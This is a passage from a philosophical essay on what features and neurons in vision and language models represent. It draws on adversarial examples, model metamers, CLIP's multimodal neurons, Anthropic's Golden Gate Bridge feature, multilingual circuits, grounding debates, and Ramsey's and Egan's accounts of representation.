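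This creates a problem for anyone who labels a neuron "cat". The neuron's response to the altered dog is a mistake if the neuron represents cats, but correct if it represents a faint pattern that usually goes with cats, because the researchers put that pattern there. We can't tell which it represents from ordinary photographs, where cats and the pattern usually appear together. Ilyas and colleagues point out that ears and tails are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

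Some adversarial examples involve no such pattern. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that don't fool other networks and from which a new network can't learn anything useful about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls cases like these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. The neuron's response is much easier to call a mistake in these cases, because the data contain no regularity for it to represent.

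A pattern that predicts well may still not be a property of cats. In later work on adversarial examples, Buckner suggests that some of these patterns may be artefacts of the interaction between the data and the system that processes them, while others may be real regularities that people have missed. A lens flare, for example, is an artefact of sunlight passing through a lens. It isn't an object in the scene, but someone who understands it can use it to work out where the sun was.

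Some evidence suggests that the faint patterns aren't quirks of a single network. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on images altered to fool a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples, which suggests that they and the ResNet-50 pick up similar patterns. But the architectures could share a pattern because of how the photographs were taken or stored. To check whether the pattern belongs to cats, a researcher would need new photographs of cats from different cameras and places.

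### Images that only the network recognises

Invariance scores measure how steady a response is while the category stays the same. We can also ask how far an image can depart from the category without changing the response. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started with random noise and adjusted it until one layer of a network responded almost exactly as it did to a natural photograph. They called the result a model metamer, after the term in colour vision for mixtures of different wavelengths that look identical to people. Once one layer matches, all later layers match too, so if the photograph shows a dog, a dog neuron in a later layer would respond to the metamer as it does to the photograph.

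People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They did well with metamers made from early layers but were close to chance (about 6%) with those made from the last layers. Many of these last-layer images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the study, and networks trained without category labels gave similar results. Networks trained to recognise spoken words produced metamers that sounded like noise.

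Training on stylized images didn't make the metamers easier for people to recognise, so reliance on texture can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training, in which a network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly, did help, but people still recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural images.

Networks were also bad at recognising each other's metamers. Josh McDermott, the study's senior author, attributes this in an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences account to "idiosyncratic invariances", which one network has and others lack. This supports the earlier assumption that the dog units of two networks don't fire for exactly the same images.

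What networks have in common may be closer to what people see. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that images made to match several networks at once were easier to recognise. This didn't fully hold for vision transformers, a newer type of network. Groups of standard transformers produced images that looked unnatural and were unrecognisable, while groups of adversarially trained ones produced images that looked natural but were still hard to recognise.

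How human-like a network seems depends heavily on how researchers generate the images. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) first generated images with no constraint except that they match the network's response to a target photograph. For an ordinary ResNet-50, people judged the result to be closer to the target photograph than to the starting noise only 5% of the time. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the figure was 99.5%. But when Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched the network's response while looking as different as possible from the target, they found them for the adversarially trained networks too. A method that favours smooth, natural-looking images makes a network seem more human-like.

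Metamers therefore show what can activate a feature, which may be very different from what usually does. Since noise of this kind wasn't used in training, the response can count as an error under a theory that bases content on training history. But the metamers are evidence against the simplest alternatives to "dog". If noise with no visible fur or outline produces the full response, neither is necessary for it, at least in a form that people would recognise.

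### A spider, a costume and a word

In the opposite case, people easily recognise the things that trigger a neuron, but those things look nothing alike. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One neuron on its vision side responds to photographs of spiders, people dressed as Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and the written word "spider". In 2005, neuroscientists had reported a similar neuron in a person's brain, which responded to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name.

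These triggers share no texture or outline, so the neuron isn't just responding to appearance. But it doesn't seem to represent spiders either, since one of the triggers, Spider-Man, isn't a spider. Other neurons respond to associated things with varying strength. More than 90% of the images that activated one neuron most strongly were related to Donald Trump, while pictures of close colleagues such as Mike Pence activated it more weakly. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* compares these neurons to the topic features of language models, which respond to a subject in general.

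Because such neurons respond to writing, a written word can change how the model classifies an object. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after OpenAI's researchers stuck a handwritten "iPod" note on it. Goh and colleagues tested this on a larger scale by printing a word eight times over photographs. CLIP classified a picture of a chihuahua as "pizza" with 83.7% confidence when "pizza" was printed on it. When the word was "trash", CLIP classified about 95% of a thousand photographs as "waste container", although the text covered less than 8% of the pixels.

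If an iPod neuron is responsible for the answer about the apple, we could say the neuron is mistaken, because there is an apple in front of the camera and no iPod. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* discusses such cases under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". Its example is a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank. People can tell a word from the thing it names, though they are slower and make more mistakes when they have to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour (the Stroop effect). They can take more time over a difficult case, but CLIP can't, and Goh and colleagues found that it made very many errors on the same task.

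However, the neuron may represent something broader, such as "this image has something to do with iPods", which is true of the apple with the note. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and a picture containing the word "iPod" might well be an advertisement or a photograph of a box, with a caption that mentions iPods. Responding to the word would then have helped with the matching, just as responding to the device did. On this reading, the mistake comes later, when someone uses the model to name objects and it gives the picture's topic instead of the object in it.

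The wider reading seems better for the neuron, although the classification is an error. If the neuron were only about the device, a whole class of its ordinary, useful responses would count as mistakes. A neuron could still be wrong on the wider reading. For example, the Spider-Man neuron might respond to the label on a spider plant, although the picture has nothing to do with spiders or superheroes.

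A researcher could help settle whether the neuron represents the topic or the device itself by increasing its activation and comparing the model's scores for two captions, "an apple with a note that says iPod" and "a music player with a screen". Both scores should rise if the neuron represents the topic, whereas the second should rise at the expense of the first if it represents the device.

### Selectivity, meaning and language

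Some researchers doubt that responding selectively to a category shows any understanding of it. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, trained a small network to sort pictures into six categories: biological cells, Labradors, fire ants, sports cars, roses and ice. He showed it human faces and houses, which it had never learned to classify. A simple classifier could tell faces from houses 86% of the time using only the activations of the network's six output units.

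The sports-car unit's average activation was 4.59 for sports cars, 0.47 for faces and −1.54 for houses, so a neuroscientist who tested only faces and houses might have called it a face neuron. A pair of units trained to distinguish desks from fried rice could also tell faces from houses with 73% accuracy. A researcher could similarly mislabel a feature as "dog" after comparing dogs with only a few other things.

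Kreiman holds that semantic encoding requires abstraction beyond appearance. A neuron that met this standard would respond similarly to a tennis ball and a tennis racket, but differently to a tennis ball and a lemon. In 2019, he knew of no neuron that responded in the same way to a tennis ball, a racket, a court and the word "Wimbledon". CLIP's neurons come fairly close, but they also show that meeting Kreiman's standard is different from representing a kind of thing. The Spider-Man neuron is a poor spider detector because it links things that look different. A unit could also represent dogs by their looks without linking them to leads and kennels, and Kreiman allows that his units might have a "concrete visual shape semantics".

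CLIP learned its associations from captions, but López-Rubio argues in *Throwing light on black boxes* that networks don't need language to form categories. Networks trained to label whole scenes, such as dining rooms and airports, develop units for chairs and airplanes although nobody labels those objects. Image-generating networks have such units too. When researchers switch on the unit for doors, the network adds a door that suits its surroundings, but it often adds none if they try to put one in the sky. López-Rubio concludes that these categories are present in the images and don't depend on grammar or human labels.

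The evidence supports the claim that networks can learn to group chairs without being given the word "chair". But people may still have influenced the categories. They chose the scene labels, and chairs help identify a dining room because people furnish dining rooms with them. Researchers also found the units by comparing them with categories people had marked in the pictures, so a unit that matched no human category would have counted as uninterpretable.

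López-Rubio defines a category as a set of possible images, and a unit's own category as the set of images that activate it above a threshold. This is another problem, because the unit can then never be wrong, and its category contains pictures of chairs instead of chairs.

### Should the categories be ours?

Most of these experiments use human judgement as the standard. A network fails if it sorts by texture where people sort by shape, or if it recognises an image that people can't. This makes sense for chairs, because people invented the category and decide what belongs in it. People also disagree about whether bar stools and beanbags are chairs, so a unit that responds weakly to a beanbag may match the category quite well. López-Rubio notes that networks often have several units for one category, each with slightly different triggers. A typical chair activates nearly all of them and a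 borderline one activates only some, so the network's category has blurred edges, as ours does.

Human judgement is a worse standard where people lack the relevant concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, which play the same causal roles as the concepts in some tasks but not in others. For instance, a network might sort photographs of dogs perfectly yet fail at a task that requires connecting dogs with legs, fur and ears. Someone who has the concept can make such connections and add new ones, and Boge doubts that networks trained on a single objective can do this.

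The problem is named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's movements. Researchers often worry that a network relies on a similar trick. Boge worries about the reverse, that a network succeeds because it has found a real and general property that humans have no concept of. His main example of a scientific network is AlphaFold2, which in 2020 predicted the structures of about two thirds of a set of test proteins to within experimental accuracy. If one of its features tracks an unknown property of proteins, the closest human label will be wrong, and a low match with human categories won't be evidence against the feature. Researchers would have to test the feature on new proteins instead, which could also show whether it was one of Buckner's artefacts.

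Biological kinds fall somewhere between chairs and unknown properties of proteins. People have a word for dogs, but an animal is a dog because of its ancestry, which a photograph doesn't show. The thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial, looked a lot like a dog but was more closely related to kangaroos. If a dog neuron fires at a picture of one, it is responding to appearance rather than ancestry. A person who had never heard of thylacines would also go by appearance, and we don't usually conclude that such a person has no concept of dogs.

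In the 1970s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why people could talk about gold long before they could distinguish it from everything that looked like it. They used the word for whatever had the same underlying nature as their samples, and they relied on experts to say what that was. An image classifier has no such intention. The nearest equivalent is its labels, which come from people who do rely on experts. If the labels are what connect its neuron to the species, part of the neuron's content comes from the people who labelled the data.

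Another philosopher, Richard Boyd, offers a way to avoid relying on the labels. He held that a biological kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some underlying mechanism. Dogs share their fur, outline, gait and bark because of common descent and development. If a neuron stops firing whenever the fur is missing, it probably represents fur. But a neuron that keeps firing when any one of the cues is missing can't be tracking a single cue, and the kind explains why the cues it relies on occur together. That is a reason to say that the neuron represents dogs, and that its firing in response to a thylacine is an error, since the thylacine's similar looks have a different cause.

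Someone could still argue that the neuron represents only the cluster of dog-like looks, which the thylacine has too, rather than dogs themselves. Dogs fit both descriptions and cars fit neither, so only look-alikes can distinguish them. If no look-alikes appeared in training, the network's past successes can't show which description is right. The case for "dog" then depends on whether the best explanation of those successes has to include what makes those looks occur together.

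## Text-trained models: whether words alone can reach the things they name

A photograph of a dog normally exists because a dog stood in front of a camera. The word "dog" is less closely connected to dogs, since people also write it about dogs that are absent, dead or fictional. A language model's immediate input is text, so one of its features could correlate perfectly with the word or the topic but only weakly with the presence of dogs. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, regards this as a significant hurdle for the view that a model's states carry information about things by way of words.

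Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty in 2020 with a thought experiment that Williams retells. Two people on separate desert islands send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering one of the people in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has no way to connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think that a model trained only on text is in the same position.

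Take a feature that becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. It could represent at least three things:

- the words "Golden Gate Bridge";
- the topic, so that its content is "this text is about the Golden Gate Bridge";
- the bridge itself, in roughly the way that a name stands for it.

Testing a Golden Gate Bridge feature on translations can rule out that it represents particular words. It is much harder to tell whether the feature represents the bridge itself or only the topic of texts about it, because a name isn't true or false until it is used in a statement, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge is orange", and then it is the statement that is true or false. We therefore need to look at how the model combines the feature with others, as well as what activates it. Even if the feature represents only the topic, it isn't purely about text, because we can't say what the texts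 have in common without mentioning the bridge.

### The Golden Gate Bridge in six languages

*Scaling Monosemanticity* describes a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Anthropic's researchers found in 2024 using a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They collected about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature, and a second model rated each from 0 (irrelevant to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Some weaker activations were on references to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

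The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge at the unit's median activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* had already argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. It also suggests several reasons for the weak ones, including that the SAE may be flawed and that activation strength may represent the model's confidence. "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore describes the unit well only when it is strongly active.

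To check that the unit responds reliably, the researchers tested it on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every language, the unit was the most active on average. Six sentences are a small sample, but they are enough to show that the unit doesn't depend on the English words.

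The unit also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Claude 3 Sonnet itself accepts images, and its own training had presumably already linked pictures with words, so the result doesn't show that a model could learn to recognise the bridge from text alone. The result fits Dretske's broader condition, in which very different inputs lead to one state, though a picture of the bridge also has the bridge as its topic.

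When the researchers set the unit to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Experiments with such large activations provide little evidence about what a unit represents at ordinary levels.

### Where languages meet inside a model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how shared features work together by asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced the computation in a replacement model, where 30 million rarely active features stand in for the neurons, and then tested its predictions on the original. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in the simplified circuit for all three.

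The researchers then suppressed the features for "opposite" and switched on features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the original prompt used. When they replaced the features for size with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Another swap changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap needed six times the features' usual activation, so it is stronger evidence that the three languages share parts of the computation than of how those parts normally behave.

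For a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. They measured overlap as the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym study on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and found the same general pattern, so it doesn't depend on a learned dictionary. Hundreds of neurons strongly encode the language, most densely in the final layers, and tens encode concepts and attributes, in the early and middle layers.

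Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and also found very similar features across languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*). Many such studies support the view, summarised in *When Meanings Meet* (2026), that a model maps its input into a shared concept space, processes it there, and maps the result into the output language.

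Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, traced the order of events more precisely. They chose passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the activation at the prompt's last token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied it from a good run on an unrelated passage. At a certain layer, the copied activation switched most outputs to English, almost regardless of which passage it came from. One layer later, activations from the same passage began to improve the translation, while those from the unrelated passage made it worse. The specific non-English output language was determined much later.

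| Model | Layers | Default to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer found the same jump in a reading test with four options per question. Accuracy rose from 22% when they copied activations at layer 16 of the Gemma model to 71% at layer 17. When the activations came from a different question, accuracy was never much above chance. But the correct option has the same letter in every language, so the copied state might contain only that letter and nothing about the passage. The translation results are better evidence that the state carries content, but they also apply to only one position in the prompt, and the same information could be available at earlier layers in other positions.

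The early switch to English may mean that the "shared" features are really English words. Lindsey and colleagues think that the features are multilingual and that English is only the default output. Qian and Scherrer's results fit this view, because the English signal was the same for every passage and so can't have been an English version of the passage. But the content that follows the signal could still have an English form.

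Even a fully multilingual feature might represent nothing outside language. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested four models on fifteen languages and found mechanisms shared across languages for three grammatical phenomena. One of these is the link between a verb and an object that has moved to another part of the sentence, as in "Which book did she read?", and that link exists only in language. Constancy across languages therefore shows that a feature doesn't represent particular strings, but it can't show that the feature represents something outside language.

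### Maps and colours

Relations among features may be a better guide to what a network represents than single features. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. On a road map, for example, distances between dots match distances between towns. Place cells in a rat's brain are similar. Each cell is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. On several theories, the brain uses these relations to plan routes.

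Researchers have found such correspondences in language models. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three models sentences containing colour words and compared the activations with the colours' coordinates in a standard three-dimensional system. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes that could read the rough coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from Llama-2's activations. If such a match were enough for representation, the octopus might represent the islands, provided its memory of the signals had the right structure.

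Williams argues that a match is not enough for representation, because matches are easy to find. Distances between activations in a frog's brain might correspond by chance to distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't represent the asteroids. A less far-fetched worry is that the way people use "turquoise" and "navy" may itself mirror the relations between the colours. A model that captured only patterns of word use would then match the colours as a side effect.

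Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much information about the world can be recovered from word use alone. Static word embeddings give each word one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe that Gurnee and Tegmark had used, on nearly 40,000 places and more than 37,000 historical figures. The probes explained 50–59% of the variance in the places' coordinates and 42–57% of the variance in the figures' year of death. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported 88–91% for Llama-2.

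The language models' remaining advantage is large, but it may not come from representing locations and dates more precisely. Where Barenholtz could examine the advantage, it lay mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every method did poorly at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Some of the advantage also came from identifying which place or person a name refers to. Fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles did as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and as well as Llama-2-7B on year of death. This is strong evidence that a successful probe doesn't show that a model has gone beyond associations between words. Barenholtz doesn't apply the comparison to experiments that intervene on the model.

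But word associations may themselves reflect geography. According to *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), the map-like arrangements arise because how often two place names occur together depends mainly on how far apart the places are. Suppose two neighbouring towns are mentioned together 100 times, and this number halves with every 500 km between towns. If A and B are mentioned together 50 times, B and C 50 times, and A and C 25 times, then A and C are 1,000 km apart and B is 500 km from each. The counts and the rule are therefore enough to work out that B lies midway between A and C. The paper finds that the months form a circle for similar reasons. It proves its results for word embeddings and reports that the predictions also hold in larger models.

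The claims that the model tracks word statistics and that it tracks the map don't necessarily conflict. The places affect the model through those statistics, as a dog affects an image classifier through pixels. However, the word counts don't distinguish the map from its mirror image, which would fit them equally well. Text contains other clues, such as "north of", but the model receives those as words too.

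### When a match does some work

Williams, who builds on Shea's theory, holds that a correspondence can ground content only if the system exploits it. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the system's success must depend on how well these relations match the thing they correspond to. For example, the cells in a brain probably differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the pattern, so on this view the match grounds no content.

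Some language models respond to relations between their activations. Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick extracted a vector from a prompt on which a model went from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding this vector in other contexts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the active "Texas" features with "California" features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. The "Texas" features therefore seem to serve as an intermediate step between the city and the capital, rather than only labeling the topic.

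Success is harder to define. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but few people hear about it, so most still write "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams uses the model's training history to determine which task it has. Training on next-token prediction rewards probable text, so for a model with no other training, success means producing probable text.

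Such a model might still represent the real capitals to help it predict text. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, it could start from the correct answer, then distort it. Williams suggests a way to test this. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the pattern of real capitals differs from the pattern of frequent word pairs. Researchers could adjust a layer's activations to fit each pattern more closely in turn, and see which adjustment improves the model's predictions more.

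Chen and colleagues (2023) ran part of this experiment. They shifted two models' activations for city names towards or away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. Shifting them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, and shifting them closer helped slightly. Williams points out that the study scored answers by whether they were true rather than probable, even though the models had learned only to predict text. Chen and colleagues also didn't compare this effect with the effect of shifting activations towards a pattern of word use.

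This comparison would be informative, but frequent word pairs are a weak alternative explanation of the model's success. The next word after "the capital of Australia is" is nearly always "Canberra", so a richer pattern of word use would match the facts too. Word use and the facts differ mainly where writers make mistakes. Training on text favours a misconception that everyone repeats. But if writers make scattered mistakes about a date, the true date may be the best single guide to what the next writer will say. In such cases, the fact explains the model's success better than any one text does, which is a reason to say that the model represents the fact.

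### What words inherit from their users

Text may be linked to things by the history of its words as well as by structure. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend the externalist view that what a word refers to depends partly on how a community has used it. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because the word "elm" reached them through people who could. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model receives has this kind of history, which may be enough for the model's own words to refer. The signals in the octopus's cable also have such a history, since they came from people who had handled coconuts.

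This is a plausible account of words, but it doesn't carry over easily to features. A machine that prints "aspirin" on labels produces a word that refers to aspirin, but nothing inside the machine represents aspirin. To conclude that a feature represents what a word refers to, we also need to know what the feature does in producing the word. Externalists also usually require that a speaker intend to use a word as others do. A model may have no such intention, though its training does push it towards using words as others do.

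*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) deals directly with internal states. It starts from Stevan Harnad's example of someone who tries to learn Chinese using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Language models compute with vectors instead of symbols, but we can still ask how a vector could have a meaning that doesn't depend on a human interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this referential grounding and distinguish it from four other kinds of grounding that people often confuse with it, including sensorimotor grounding, which is a link to perception and action.

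"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that some language models, particularly those trained with human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that referential grounding requires. It also concludes that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for such grounding. A model trained on text could have states about dogs, and a model trained on photographs might have states that are only about photographs.

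Williams explains why human feedback could matter. Reviewers compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide further training. If reviewers reject an answer because it is false, its falsehood helps shape what the model does. Ordinary next-token training, by contrast, favors a false continuation if people often write it.

However, reviewers reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was Australia's capital, training would favour "Sydney", just as it favours a category that includes both dogs and coyotes when annotators label every coyote "dog". Feedback therefore tests answers against something outside text only when reviewers know the facts or check them.

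The timing is also a problem, because a bridge feature might exist before any reviewer has seen an answer and hardly change afterwards. *Scaling Monosemanticity* studied a fine-tuned model but notes that its method also works on the model before fine-tuning. On a historical theory of representation, the feature could still go from being about texts to being about a bridge, in the way that a shell can become money without changing physically. But the feature would have to contribute to answers that reviewers rewarded for being true, and researchers have rarely checked this for individual features.

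Training on text is much less of a barrier when the thing in question is itself text. A fault in a program is in the program's text, so the model has as much access to it as a human reader has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a feature for errors in computer code. It fires on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, and it fires on division by zero, where nothing is misspelt. When the researchers made its activation strongly negative, the model predicted the output that the faulty program would have produced without the fault. The feature could instead represent that an error message is about to follow, since strengthening it made the model invent an error message after correct code.

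### Can a model be answerable for what it says?

Some philosophers doubt that any link between a model's states and the world would be enough to give its words meaning. Robert Brandom's inferentialism holds that meaning depends on taking part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that the bridge opened in 1937 takes on a commitment that others can challenge, and may then have to defend or withdraw it. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) uses this idea to argue that when people talk with a language model, only the people supply the standards of correctness. They decide whether an answer counts as right, and they bear the consequences of relying on it.

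On this view, human feedback doesn't give the model standards of its own, because the reviewers still do all the judging. Making the model more capable wouldn't change this. Fenoglio's criterion is holding a position in a social practice, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it does. Even a model's accurate reports about its own internal states would only be effects of those states, not commitments. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

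The argument bears more on assertions than on features. Rats can't give reasons, but their place cells are a standard example of representation in cognitive science. An inferentialist could answer that place cells represent only in a thinner sense. That may be right, but the thinner sense is the one that matters for a bridge feature, because a feature that represents in this sense can still be mistaken and can still explain what the model does. Fenoglio's view is also compatible with Mandelkern and Linzen's, since the words "Golden Gate Bridge" in a model's answer could refer to the bridge even if the model isn't answerable for the claim.

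### Agreement between models

If photographs and text both preserve the structure of the world, models trained on either should come to resemble each other. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) argues that they do, and that the resemblance grows as models get bigger and better.

Landau and Keren explain the measure behind this claim. We can't compare two models' activations directly, because they may have different numbers of neurons and the neurons may do different jobs. Researchers instead calculate, for each model, how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs. The resulting table is called a kernel, and two models are aligned to the extent that their kernels agree. To compare an image model with a text model, researchers can use photographs for one and matching captions for the other. With invented numbers:

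| Pair of inputs | Similarity in the image model | Similarity in the text model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog, wolf | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Dog, lorry | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Wolf, lorry | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The image model and the text model are well aligned, since both treat dogs and wolves as similar and lorries as different from either. Pixels and words have very little in common as inputs, so the world seems a good candidate for the source of the agreement. Dretske reasons similarly about an animal that can detect a snake by sight or by sound.

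Some of the measured agreement comes from chance, though. Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that spurious matches can increase with model size. This can happen because unrelated activations in a space with very many dimensions tend to be nearly perpendicular. Each input then looks similar only to itself, and two kernels with this pattern agree whatever the inputs are. A simple check is to shuffle the pairs, so that the dog's photograph goes with the lorry's caption. If the alignment score is 0.30 with the right pairs and 0.25 with shuffled ones, real agreement accounts for only 0.05.

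After Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance, many of the reported alignments disappeared, but more modest ones survived. They take the surviving alignments to show that models converge on local structures useful for their tasks, a view they call "Aristotelian". Two models might both place wolves among the closest neighbours of dogs but differ in how far they place either animal from lorries.

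Even perfect alignment would not settle what a model's states represent. If dogs and wolves have a similarity of 0.8, cars and lorries also have 0.8, and every other pair has 0.1, then swapping dogs with cars and wolves with lorries leaves the table of similarities unchanged. So nothing in the table makes one state about dogs and another about cars. The researchers know which state goes with which category because they supplied the inputs. But those inputs were photographs and captions, and the table describes the similarities among them just as well as those among animals and vehicles.

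Alignment also doesn't distinguish accuracy from error, which Landau and Keren connect with Fodor's disjunction problem. If two models both mistook whales for a kind of fish, the shared mistake would raise their alignment score as much as shared knowledge would. Landau and Keren accept a weaker claim, that models may converge on a similar statistical account of whatever produces their data. To show that the models represent reality, researchers would have to explain which states carry content, what causal role those states play, and how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks. That is close to what Williams requires of a structural correspondence.

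Photographs and captions share more than the world they describe, because people often choose what to photograph and what to mention for the same reasons. Convergence between text and image models would be more convincing on matters that photographs show but people seldom write about, such as which of two obscure dog breeds has the longer muzzle. Agreement there would be much harder to explain by shared habits of description.

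## Whether representation is a fact about the network or a way of describing it

Most of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that a feature either represents dogs or doesn't, and that we could find out which with enough evidence. Some philosophers argue that a unit like the dog unit doesn't represent anything, because it is only a link in a causal chain. Others think that what it represents depends partly on what we are trying to explain.

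### Detectors as relays

As a graduate student in the 1980s, William Ramsey asked researchers how the nodes of early neural networks functioned as representations. They often shrugged and asked what else the nodes could be doing. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), Ramsey turned his question into the "job description challenge", which requires anyone who says that a system contains representations to explain how a physical state serves as one within that system. Explaining why the state is about dogs rather than foxes is a separate task.

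Ramsey's main target is the "receptor notion", on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi points out in *Representation Re-construed* that this notion covers the edge-detecting cells of the visual cortex but also the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. Ramsey thinks that such a state is a relay, and that we could stop talking about its content without losing any explanation. Pixels activate the dog unit, which makes the output "dog" more likely. If that is all the unit does, it's hard to see what we add by saying it also represents dogs.

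The book's opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, compares representations to the celestial spheres. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a solid sphere kept the stars in position as they circled the Earth. Copernicus held that the Earth turned instead, so nothing had to carry the stars, but he kept the spheres. Ramsey suspects that researchers have similarly kept the term "representation" after dropping the theories that required it. If every inner state that responds to inputs and affects outputs counts as a representation, nobody could describe a mechanism without including representations, and finding them in a network would be no discovery.

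Ramsey does accept representations that serve as parts of an internal model. Othello-GPT is a better candidate than the dog unit because it has states that correspond to the squares of a board and uses them to predict legal moves. So Ramsey thinks there is a fact about whether a state represents, and that mere detectors do not represent.

The line between detectors and models may not be sharp, however. Suppose the dog unit's activation rises steadily with how much of the dog is visible, and later layers use the difference. The order of the activations then matches the order of the amounts, which makes the activations a very small model. Philosophers want the notion of structural representation to show that some explanations really need representations, and also to exclude trivial cases. In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) doubts that it can do both, on any way of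 understanding it.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan holds that the computation is real, but content is a description we choose. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she says that no special relation links a mental state to what it is about, and that the same state could have had a different content or none. A scientific theory of a capacity specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes and how the mechanism computes it. It also has an "ecological component", made up of general facts about the normal environment. For the dog unit, these would include the fact that dogs are usually present when it fires. Egan thinks such a theory is enough to explain how a system succeeds.

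Saying that the unit represents dogs is then a "gloss", an informal description that serves some purpose. One purpose is to sort the unit's responses into accurate ones and mistakes, which Egan thinks we can do only relative to a gloss. Egan lets the theorist choose the gloss. The frog's state can mean "fly" in an account of the frog's place in its environment, "food" in an account of its survival, and "small dark moving thing" in an account of how the mechanism works. Neander and Millikan therefore needn't disagree about the frog, since they could be explaining different things. The choice still has limits, because nothing about the dog unit's normal surroundings would support the gloss "piano".

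A commenter on the precis objected that interpretation comes in at the start, because a theorist who sets out to explain prey-catching has already described the frog in terms of content. Egan replied that the explanation needn't use the same terms as the question. That seems right, since we can ask why a medicine relieves pain and get an answer about molecules.

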